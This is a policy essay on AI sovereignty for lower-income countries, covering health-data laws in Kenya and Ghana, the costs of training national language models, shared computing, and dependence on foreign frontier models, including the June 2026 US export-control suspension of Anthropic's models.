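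Kenya's law made some difference to its health agreement with the United States. An early draft gave the United States unrestricted access to health data. After protests, the two governments changed the text so that sharing would follow Kenyan law, although Health Policy Watch's *Kenya's High Court suspends US health deal* points to a remaining loophole for the United States if a data breach occurs. In December 2025, Kenyan judges issued one order suspending the transfer of health data and a broader one halting the whole agreement, as JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* explains. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal lifted the broader order in May 2026 because a halt could lead to the deaths of patients who depend on treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The court left the privacy questions open. In November the US envoy defended the deal by describing the data as anonymised,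 according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). If the data is anonymised, much of the Data Protection Act no longer applies to it, though a rare illness in a small district can identify a patient without a name.

Ghana refused its deal in April 2026. The head of its data protection regulator objected that the Americans wanted dashboards, metadata and data models as well as records, and that ten US organisations could use them without Ghana's prior approval. That account comes from *World Insights* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article for China's state news agency, which has its own reasons to publicise African complaints about Washington. Zambia negotiated the data clauses out of its agreement and kept the aid. Zimbabwe rejected its deal, partly over data, and in September 2026 the United States announced it had ended all health assistance to the country. These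 statutes don't stop a government that badly needs the money from agreeing to share data, but they do give courts, regulators and campaigners grounds to object, and in Kenya those objections changed the text.

### The case for control and the case against strict localisation

Control over language data can give its owners leverage. A radio station with thousands of hours of Hausa speech has data that developers want and can't easily find elsewhere. If anyone may copy the archive, the station earns nothing from it, but with a licence it can ask for payment, credit or a free copy of the resulting speech tool. The Nigerian bill that would make foreign companies pay for Nigerian data applies the same idea to a whole country. This leverage depends on demand. A company is more likely to pay for Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers, than for a language with 50,000. Speakers of the smaller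 language may lose out if strict terms keep it out of models altogether.

The case for strict localisation is weaker. A cloud company that serves ten small countries from one site would need ten sites if each country required local processing, and it might decide that some of those markets weren't worth the expense. Even the "sovereign" services that American companies sell cost more and are harder to run than ordinary ones, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that favours free data flows, focuses on the burden that Kenya's transfer rules place on US technology companies. The same rules apply to Kenyan companies that rent foreign software, which have fewer lawyers to help them comply.

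Localisation can also weaken security. If a country keeps all its health records in one or two domestic data centres, a flood, a long power cut or a single intrusion can put all of them at risk. An encrypted backup abroad reduces the risk of losing them. Kenya's copy rule permits such backups and is cheaper than full localisation, though each extra copy gives thieves another target. For most clinical records, a domestic copy, ministry-held keys and a contract the ministry can leave would probably protect patients better than a ban on foreign servers. The case for keeping voter rolls and identity databases in the country is stronger, because a foreign government has more reason to want them.

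### Moving safety evidence across borders

Rules that keep patient notes in the country can also keep evidence about AI failures there. Suppose the Kenyan health ministry's model misreads a patient's note and outputs an instruction for a nurse to double a dose. To find the fault, the developer would want the note, the answer and the usage logs. If the ministry used an overseas service, the developer may already have all of them. If it ran an open-weight model locally, the only copies are in Nairobi, and the note is sensitive personal data. Kenya's Data Protection Act requires the patient's consent before the note can go abroad, but the patient may be dead or impossible to trace. The Act has a broad exemption for processing "necessary for national security or public interest", but a cautious official would still send nothing, because an official who interpreted the exemption too generously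 could face prosecution.

Foreign evaluators who want real clinical notes as test data would face the same obstacle. But much safety evidence contains no personal data. These laws don't stop a Kenyan tester from sending abroad a list of prompts that got a model to help with a cyberattack, or a table of its error rates. They restrict sharing mainly when a failure involves real people, and those are the cases where a lower-income state may hold evidence that nobody else has.

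Testing inside the country avoids most of the problem. A foreign institute sends its test to Nairobi, local staff run it where the data is stored, and only the scores leave the country. Kenyan law already allows this if the ministry has a lawful basis for using the notes. Letting the institute log in from London would be riskier, because the Data Protection (General) Regulations count access to an organisation's systems as data sharing. But in-country testing requires chips and trained staff, which many ministries lack.

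Redacted reports are also legal, as long as nobody can work out who the patient was. But redaction can remove the detail that caused the error, such as an unusual combination of drugs. Staff could instead write a note about a fictional patient and check whether it triggers the same mistake. If it does, the developer can reproduce the error without any real record leaving the country.

Kenya's Data Protection Act exempts personal data that an organisation uses only for research, if the results identify nobody and the work meets the Act's other conditions. A university study of model errors would fit this exemption fairly well, but a company repairing its own product might not qualify because it also has a commercial purpose. The Act has no exemption specifically for AI safety work, but section 54 lets the Commissioner create new exemptions without an amendment by parliament. Nigeria's 2025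 directive anticipates joint investigations with foreign regulators, according to IAPP, which could give officials a way to exchange evidence about AI failures that involve personal data.

A safety exemption would be new, and governments that have just argued with Washington over health records would have good reason to distrust it. A company could ask for thousands of patient notes to investigate one fault and then train its next model on them. The exemption would need to name the recipient, limit the material to what the investigation requires, forbid any other use and set a date for deletion. Kenya's regulator already recommends similar terms for ordinary transfer contracts, and drafters could reuse much of that language.

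## What it takes to build a national model

A government with good records and a working data law still needs chips, electricity, engineers and a lot of text to produce a language model. How much it needs depends mostly on how much of the model it builds itself.

### Three routes

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each batch, software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. The developer controls all the training text and how the model splits words into tokens. The splitting matters a lot for some languages, because models trained on Latin scripts tend to break other scripts into many small fragments and lose some of the meaning, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

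The second route starts from a foreign open-weight model. In continued pretraining, developers continue the original training process on a large body of new text, which can teach the model a language it handles poorly. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples to improve the model at particular tasks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only small modules added to the model.

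On the third route, an agency rents a finished model and builds a service around it. Many such services use retrieval-augmented generation. When a resident asks how to renew a driving licence, the software searches a database of official documents for relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. The agency can correct an outdated answer by editing the database, without retraining the model.

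The table lists one project for each route. The details come from the World Bank, Syed and colleagues, and *South-South AI Collaboration*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Sharma and Munga (2026).

| Project | Starting point | Languages | Size | Backers and hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM, South Africa | None; trained from scratch | Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu | 400 million parameters | Lelapa AI, a private company; can run on a smartphone | Free to download |
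| Latam-GPT, coordinated from Chile | Meta's Llama 3 | Mainly Spanish and Portuguese | More than 8 terabytes of data | Chile's national AI centre, with over 60 institutions from 15 countries | Launched |
| Boti, Buenos Aires | An existing model, not retrained | Spanish | Covers more than 1,300 government procedures | The city government, with Amazon Web Services | In wide use on WhatsApp |

InkubaLM is a modest model that handles tasks such as translation and judging whether a text is positive or negative, but it is not suited to complex work such as drafting a law. The nearest example of a general-purpose model trained from scratch with state support is India's Sarvam. The Indian government gave its developer access to more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, and the two resulting models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Syed and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly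 $30 million.

Latam-GPT's developers got a capable base model for free, but they depend on Meta to release the next one. Meta has since launched its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights, so a future Latam-GPT may have to start from another company's model.

### The arithmetic of training

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the computing that a training run requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

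A model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to predict one token. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

Suppose a country trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run would take 6 × 10²² operations. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 42,000 hours, or nearly five years. With 256 such chips, the run would take about a week. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, it would cost about $125,000.

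All four inputs (model size, number of tokens, chip speed and rental price) are assumptions, and the cost changes in proportion to each. India rents chips to local developers at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour, and at that price the same run would cost about $30,000. The token count is the least realistic assumption for many countries. Far fewer than a trillion tokens of Hausa exist in digital form, so a Nigerian model of this kind would be trained mostly on English.

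The figure also leaves out most of a project's spending. Ten engineers on $50,000 a year would cost four times as much as the chips. The team would have to collect and clean the data, and it would probably run many smaller experiments and lose some runs to hardware faults. Then it would have to serve the model to users. Serving takes about two operations per parameter per token, so it would use as much computing as training did once the model had processed 3 trillion tokens. A service with a million daily users, each accounting for 3,000 tokens a day, would reach that total in under three years.

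Frontier models take far more computation. Syed and colleagues describe a frontier run as 25,000 chips working for 90 days. At the speed assumed above, that is about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1,300 times as many as in the example. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took even more, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and today's leading models have probably exceeded that.

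Laws that single out powerful models set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶. The example falls short of the first by a factor of about 170 and of the second by about 1,700. Most national models will therefore fall outside these rules, whether or not they are safe. Training compute can also be a misleading measure when a country adapts somebody else's model, because a little further training on a very capable base produces a very capable model.

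### What a larger model would cost Brazil and Mexico

A 10-billion-parameter model may be too weak for legal or administrative work. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* whether Brazil and Mexico could afford a larger model that still fell well short of the frontier. They fixed the training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ operations, fifty times the compute in the example above. This is roughly the amount the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

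They then considered training runs of 90 and 150 days on either Nvidia's H100 or the older A100, which is easier to find second-hand. To get the number of chips, they divided the total operations by the product of the training time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and 0.552, the share of peak speed they expected a real run to achieve. They priced an H100 at $33,000 and an A100 at $12,000, added 30 percent for the rest of the machine, and added electricity at each country's industrial rate.

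| Chip | Schedule | Chips needed, by the study's formula | Published total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 90 days | about 350 | $13.9 million |
| H100 | 150 days | about 210 | $8.4 million |
| A100 | 90 days | about 2,240 | $32.6 million |
| A100 | 150 days | about 1,340 | $19.7 million |

Malagon and colleagues compared each option with three limits: 50,000 chips, from a proposed US export rule; 10 megawatts of power, above which a city site would typically need its own substation; and $52 million, based on one year's investment in a Mexican public internet programme. All four options were within all three limits. The A100s on a 90-day schedule would draw the most power, peaking at 1.49 megawatts, which is above the 1 megawatt at which the researchers expect a city site to need extra permits or a stronger transformer.

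The most useful finding for a finance ministry is that a government can buy 40 percent fewer chips if it trains its model over 150 days instead of 90. The electricity bill hardly changes, since fewer chips run for longer, and it stays below $400,000 in every case.

The study's cost estimates look too low. Malagon and colleagues say they included Brazil's 16 percent import duty on chips, but their totals for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical, even though the duty would add about $2 million to the 90-day H100 option and $5 million to the A100 one. They also assume the H100s run at 55 percent of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision mode that the A100 lacks. At the slower speed in the earlier example, the 90-day run would need about 960 H100s, and the hardware would cost $41 million. If both chips used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 option's saving over the A100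 option would shrink from more than half to about a seventh. So a country that can get only older chips may be at less of a disadvantage than the study implies.

The totals cover hardware and electricity but not salaries, data or failed runs, so it would be safer to treat $8 million to $14 million as a minimum. Brazil or Mexico could afford even several times that sum. Mexico's government has given its public internet programme about $700 million a year. The decision would be much harder for Malawi or Togo.

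### Electricity, water and emissions

The environmental impact of a national computing centre depends heavily on its location. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips running all year in each of several countries. They assumed evaporative cooling, the cooling method that uses the most water.

| Location | Cooling water, million litres a year | CO₂, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
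| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

Kenya's emissions are relatively low because about 90 percent of its electricity comes from clean sources, mostly geothermal, hydropower and wind, while Bangladesh burns fossil fuels for nearly all of its power. Running the same computation on rented hardware in Sweden would emit only 412 tonnes. Syed and colleagues calculated these figures from national averages rather than measuring emissions at real sites, and intend them only for rough comparison. The ranking of countries by emissions is still fairly reliable, since the carbon intensity of their grids varies more than any other factor in the model.

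One cluster of this size won't cause a national water shortage, although it could strain a small town's supply in a drought. In the Emirates, where people use more than 500 litres a day each, the cluster would consume about as much water as 190 residents. Immersion cooling, in which the chips sit in a bath of fluid, would cut that by 98 percent. The much larger commercial sites are a more serious concern. India's 271 data centres used about 150 billion litres in 2024, partly from river basins that also irrigate farms.

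Floods may be a bigger problem for data centres in Bangladesh than a lack of water. More than a fifth of the country floods in an average year. Syed and colleagues scored 15 existing or planned data centre sites for climate and grid risks, and Dhaka had the highest risk score. Konza, the technology city that Kenya is building outside Nairobi, had the lowest. Under Bangladesh's draft national AI policy, the government would buy chips centrally, but the draft doesn't specify where to put them.

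How a country builds its model makes an even bigger difference than where. By the same estimates, a frontier training run uses 68,850 megawatt-hours, a run on 4,096 chips uses 3,760, and a week of LoRA fine-tuning on eight chips uses 1.7. Syed and colleagues conclude that poorer countries should prefer fine-tuning and small models. That is sensible where fine-tuning is enough, but these jobs achieve different things. A week on eight chips can teach a model to answer questions in the format a clinic wants, but probably not a language that was almost absent from its original training.

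### Sharing chips and language data

A country that buys 350 chips for one training run needs other work for them afterwards. Chips lose value quickly, and if they sit idle half the time, each hour of useful work costs twice as much. The World Bank warns that local computing centres can become "stranded infrastructure" in places without enough engineers, start-ups and affordable power. Several countries sharing a cluster are more likely to keep it busy.

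South Africa already shares public computing on a small scale. Its publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing also serves researchers elsewhere in southern Africa. Sharma and Munga see regional access as an option for countries that can't maintain their own supercomputer. They are more cautious about India's approach, in which private companies own the chips and the government pays up to 40 percent of the rental cost, or all of it for start-ups building foundation models. Few smaller states have India's budget, engineers or leverage with suppliers.

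Private companies are also building shared capacity. Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data centre company, is working with Nvidia on a $700 million "AI factory" project with data centres in five countries. Syed and colleagues estimate that Africa has about 15,000 specialised AI chips. Cassava's project could add a good deal to that, and a start-up in one African country could rent chips in another. But a commercial operator sets the prices and decides who gets access, and Nvidia still supplies the hardware. Governments should not expect many jobs either, since a $300 million American government investment in another company, Africa Data Centres, created roughly 100 direct jobs.

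Donors offer a third source. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced that Italy's supercomputing consortium Cineca and a UN-backed AI hub awarded 1.5 million chip-hours to 130 African innovators in February 2026. If those chips are as fast as the one in the earlier example, the award would cover about 36 training runs of that size. An equal split would give each recipient a little over a quarter of one run. That is plenty for fine-tuning and building applications, but the award gives recipients no say over what happens when the hours run out.

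The data laws also complicate shared computing, since patient notes sent from Kenya to a cluster in South Africa would count as a transfer abroad. The World Bank points to common rules under the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as a way to make such transfers easier. It also suggests "data embassies", like Estonia's in Luxembourg, where a country stores data abroad but keeps legal control of it.

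Language data is easier to share than chips because one country can use it without leaving less for others. In July 2026, the mobile industry association GSMA and representatives of Nigeria, Togo, Kenya, Namibia and Benin announced ATLAS Umoja AI, a project to pool datasets, expertise and good practice for African languages (O'Grady, *Industry and governments support African AI language initiative*). So far the project is mainly a promise to cooperate. Yoruba speakers live in both Nigeria and Benin, so a shared collection would save the two governments from paying for the same recordings twice.

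Two projects show how institutions can share data. Institutions that contribute to Latam-GPT generally keep ownership of their data and license it for specific uses, such as training and testing models. In Malawi, the National Language Data Trust signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. The World Bank, a partner in the project, says this increased the supply of high-quality Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The preliminary cost was under $10 per hour of audio, so the collection may have cost around $100,000, less than the chips for the 10-billion-parameter model. Researchers can use it for non-commercial work, and companies would pay a subscription that returns money to the broadcasters.

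### Applications or models

Some development specialists think poorer countries should leave model-building to others. Vota (2025), in *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*, argues that they should aim to be the best at applying global models. He notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, and that four American companies spent over $100 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in half a year. He guesses that perhaps a tenth of uses, such as military systems, need local control. For health, farming and schools, he considers global models better. His example is Intelehealth, a telemedicine platform he calls "our" own, which he says halved the time to diagnosis by using generic models tuned to local conditions.

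*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, similarly warns that countries without access to the best systems will end up depending on countries that have it. But it recommends small models for local needs rather than skipping models entirely.

Hardly any of these governments are trying to build a model like GPT-4, so Vota's cost comparison is weaker evidence against national models than it seems. The computing for a 10-billion-parameter model costs about one eight-hundredth of his figure. A better argument against national models is that they go out of date. A ministry that rents a model gets a stronger one whenever the supplier upgrades, while a national model stays as it is until someone pays for the next version. Renting has also become so cheap that a government could spend millions on a model and find that a better one costs almost nothing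 to use. The World Bank reports that the price of processing a million tokens at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from $20 in late 2022 to seven cents two years later.

The World Bank also warns, in its report's chapter on political power, that AI sovereignty could become a "development trap". It argues that chips, data centres and models are cheaper when many countries share the same suppliers. A government that builds its own gives up those savings and has less to spend on schools and clinics. According to the World Bank, the more countries do this, the more expensive it becomes for all of them, and small states suffer most.

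The first half of this argument is convincing. The second half is weaker for the states in question, since Togo's purchases are too small to affect what Kenya pays, and the World Bank gives no estimate of the effect. The passage is about strategies that also include making chips, subsidising data centres and localising data, so it is not an argument against every national model. It recommends open-weight models and coalitions of countries as a middle path, and elsewhere the same report describes Latam-GPT as an example of adapting AI to local needs. At the launch, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said more bluntly that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*.

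Supporters of national models can reply that an application is limited by the model underneath it. If the model can't follow a question in Hausa, a database of excellent Hausa documents won't help much. The World Bank cites tests in which language models scored about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. In another study, replacing one key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 percent to about 65 percent. A government should test current models itself before it spends money on training. Where the gap remains, somebody has to change the model itself, although that could be a foreign developer using Malawi's recordings.

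The second reply is that building a model develops skills. Nearly 200 professionals worked on Latam-GPT, and people who have trained a model are better placed to find out why one fails. That benefit is real but hard to measure, and a country loses it if its engineers emigrate. Countries also need people who can use AI well, whoever built it. In a Kenyan trial described by the World Bank, researchers gave small business owners an assistant that ran on GPT-4. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse than before.

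The third argument for a national model is bargaining power. A ministry that can move its service to another model has a better chance of refusing a price rise. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open-source models much better than reliance on closed ones. But most of this leverage comes from being able to run a good open-weight model, which a government can do without having trained the model or given it a national name. Chatham House also suggests that a national model could win public trust, but doubts whether people would adopt one.

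Language is therefore the best reason to train anything, and it applies to some countries much more than others. A health ministry could start by testing several existing models on real questions from its clinics. If the models work well in the local language but lack local facts, retrieval should fix most of the problem. If they do a particular task badly, a week of fine-tuning may be enough. Continued pretraining makes sense when the models work poorly in the language and the country has enough text and speech to train them on. Training from scratch is hard to justify for a small state unless it wants a model as compact as InkubaLM, or no existing model can handle its script.

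## Dependence on foreign frontier models

Even a government that trains a small model for a local language will probably rent a foreign one for harder tasks. The supplier, or the supplier's home government, can then withdraw or change the service.

| Control point | What the supplier or its government can do | What the customer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse or delay new sales | Installed machines, until they wear out |
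| Cloud account | Suspend it, or stop offering a model on it | Any data it has copied elsewhere |
| Model access | Block users by country, nationality or name | Other models, if it has tested them |
| Updates | Change the model's behaviour or filters | The old version, but only of a downloaded model |
| Price | Raise it, or move a model to a dearer plan | The choice to pay or leave |
| Terms of use | Add conditions, such as keeping customers' data | The choice to accept or leave |

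A block on model access takes effect within hours, whereas a chip ban takes months or years to do harm. It can also affect people who have never dealt with the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an export control on a model can cover any internal tool or automated agent that sends prompts to it. A Nairobi start-up, for example, could lose a feature of its booking app because a contractor's software relied on an American model.

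Local servers offer little protection. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that US export jurisdiction generally follows the technology and the company, wherever the hardware is. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes the first broad rule of this kind, which the US government wrote in January 2025 to cover both AI models and large clusters of advanced chips. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, but the government rescinded it before it took effect.

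### Who received Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release openly and gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic described the work as a security priority for democratic states and warned that such abilities could help adversaries of the United States and its allies.

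About 50 organisations took part at first, and they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme was initially open only to American participants. Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, writes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats complained to him about this. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of these countries, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight in western Europe. India is the only one of the 14 that is not rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The newspaper's list is incomplete, so a few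 organisations in those regions may have had access.

By April, Indian officials were asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, its AI model that can find flaws in software, and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had called the threat "unprecedented" at a meeting on bank security, ThePrint reported. By June the company had given Indian organisations access, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India*. South Africa's central bank governor sits on the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators that Anthropic agreed to brief about the flaws Mythos had found, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026). A briefing would help South African regulators prepare, but it wouldn't let them scan a bank's code.

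Countries outside the programme may need the protection most. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because attackers may target places with weaker defences. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, says that the risk over the next few years depends partly on who has the most advanced tools and enough computing power to run them.

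These countries still get some of the benefit. Anthropic chose many partners because other organisations depend on their code. When a partner fixes a flaw in its operating system, a bank in Lagos gets the fix in its next update. But a tax portal that a Nigerian firm wrote for one state government gets no such help. How much its owners lose is uncertain. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which is what defenders need most.

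Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A country that has to wait for general release could therefore get the defensive tool at about the same time as its attackers get a comparable model.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. The company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

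The order was an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, a notice that a particular company needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. The blog post *America Switched Off My AI* (2026) describes a paying customer in South Africa who had used Fable 5 earlier that week and then found only a message that the model was unavailable.

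The government was worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and could get the model to identify flaws in software. How serious this was remains in dispute. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the method could expose the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model, and that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. His account appears in *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

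Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but the government gave little detail about its own evidence, so its case was hard for outsiders to judge.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon before the June order. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

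On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide through its own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, and Anthropic was still discussing with the government when Glasswing partners abroad could have Mythos 5.

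When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often, sending them to an older model. Many subscribers could use Fable 5 within their existing plans only until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Since the launch, Anthropic had also required customers' data to be retained for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. A Kenyan hospital that had promised patients that no foreign company would store their notes would have had to break that promise or forgo the model. These terms all had ordinary reasons, but they show how much a foreign customer has to accept without being able to negotiate.

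The shutdown probably did little direct damage in lower-income countries, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Abdillahi says that few institutions had come to depend on it, which is more convincing than ICTworks' account that African ministries, start-ups and clinics were beginning to build on it.

### A safety measure that looked like a kill switch

The US government stopped the release of a model because it feared misuse, a power many safety advocates want governments to have. Abroad, the order mostly caused concern. President Emmanuel Macron said France wouldn't buy models from American companies if Washington could "just flip the switch" overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Stanford FSI likewise found that, although the incident drew attention to dangerous capabilities, the main international reaction was concern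 about a US "kill switch", which reinforced fears of unilateral control.

The form of the order encouraged this reading. A flaw in a model's safeguards is dangerous whoever exploits it, and a normal product recall would apply to every user, but the Commerce Department barred only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, Americans could have kept using the same model with the same flaw. Export law may have been the fastest tool available, but it sorts people by nationality, and officials in Paris or Delhi could see that the order excluded them.

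Anthropic says the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Importing states have good reason to want that too, because a model that helps criminals attack banks threatens Kenya whether or not Kenyans can use it, and Kenya cannot stop its release. Kenya could legitimately object to a block imposed without notice, published reasons or any chance to appeal.

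The episode could also discourage people from sharing safety findings. It began when researchers found a weakness and the government learned of their report. If a Kenyan tester found a similar weakness, her government might now worry that reporting it would lead to the country losing access. Perhaps nobody has acted on this incentive, but a promise to respond to reports with repairs before resorting to shutdowns would help remove it.

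Lower-income governments said much less in public than European ones. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, days after the order, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Kenya's president, William Ruto, also attended, but neither his government nor Nigeria's appears to have issued a statement on the cut-off. In Nigeria, a security consultant told BusinessDay that questions about who controls data and AI systems belong in cabinet meetings and national security councils.

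Kenya next publicly sought closer ties with Anthropic. In July its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, reportedly met the company's chief executive in California to discuss health care, education and training for public servants (Lusige, 2026, *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*). The reported priorities included safety and local technical skills, but not guaranteed continued access. A government with few alternatives may see little to gain from criticising a supplier it hopes to work with.

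### A queue for the strongest models

At the Evian summit, G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A diplomatic source said in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* that the partners could be countries or companies. The leaders were still discussing the idea on the last day, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Even close allies were not assured of a place. According to ASPI, DW reported that Washington had refused a British request for an exemption, but the British government denied having made one.

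According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary preview in which the US government can examine powerful models, as defined by a classified threshold, before any trusted partner. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access, along with staff and computing power for tests. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

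Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and that critics saw the June controls as licensing under another name. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which supports the critics' view.

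The Commerce Department kept the power to impose such controls after these ones ended. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. By that reasoning, the department could send a similar letter about another model just as quickly.

It is less clear whether Washington could keep such an order in force. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. That is plausible for Fable 5, though the government also obtained new safeguards and promises from Anthropic before it relented. Washington would have less reason to back down over a model with no close rival.

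Abdillahi sees a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold weaker versions abroad. The controls eventually failed because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, foreign governments pushed back and businesses wanted to sell. The EU obtained looser rules for its members first, and African states benefited later without having shaped the outcome. A similar division in AI could matter a lot to the people who protect a country's banks, though it would matter little to a ministry that summarises meeting notes.

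### Several suppliers and a local fallback

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the shutdown by saying it is "never a good idea to have one option". A second supplier is usually the cheapest protection. On 12 June, a Fable 5 customer whose software allowed it could switch to an older Anthropic model or to GPT-5.5 within minutes. But a second American company offers little protection against the American government. To guard against that risk, a ministry needs a supplier in another jurisdiction or a model it can run itself.

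Chinese open-weight models meet both conditions. Some governments are considering them as a base for their own systems, according to a UMass Amherst summary of a column by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman. American companies use them too. ASPI reports that Microsoft was considering a version of China's DeepSeek V4, run on its own servers, as a cheaper option for one of its products.

Abdillahi objects that a move to Chinese suppliers replaces one foreign dependency with another, pointing to content controls that serve the Chinese state and past allegations of back doors in infrastructure. Her objection is strongest for Chinese cloud services and network equipment. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded, but the model would still carry any political slant from its training, and the ministry would need to test its safeguards. The supply of new versions is also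 uncertain. ASPI cites a former regional head at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, who warned that some Chinese developers may publish fewer open models if they can't make money from them.

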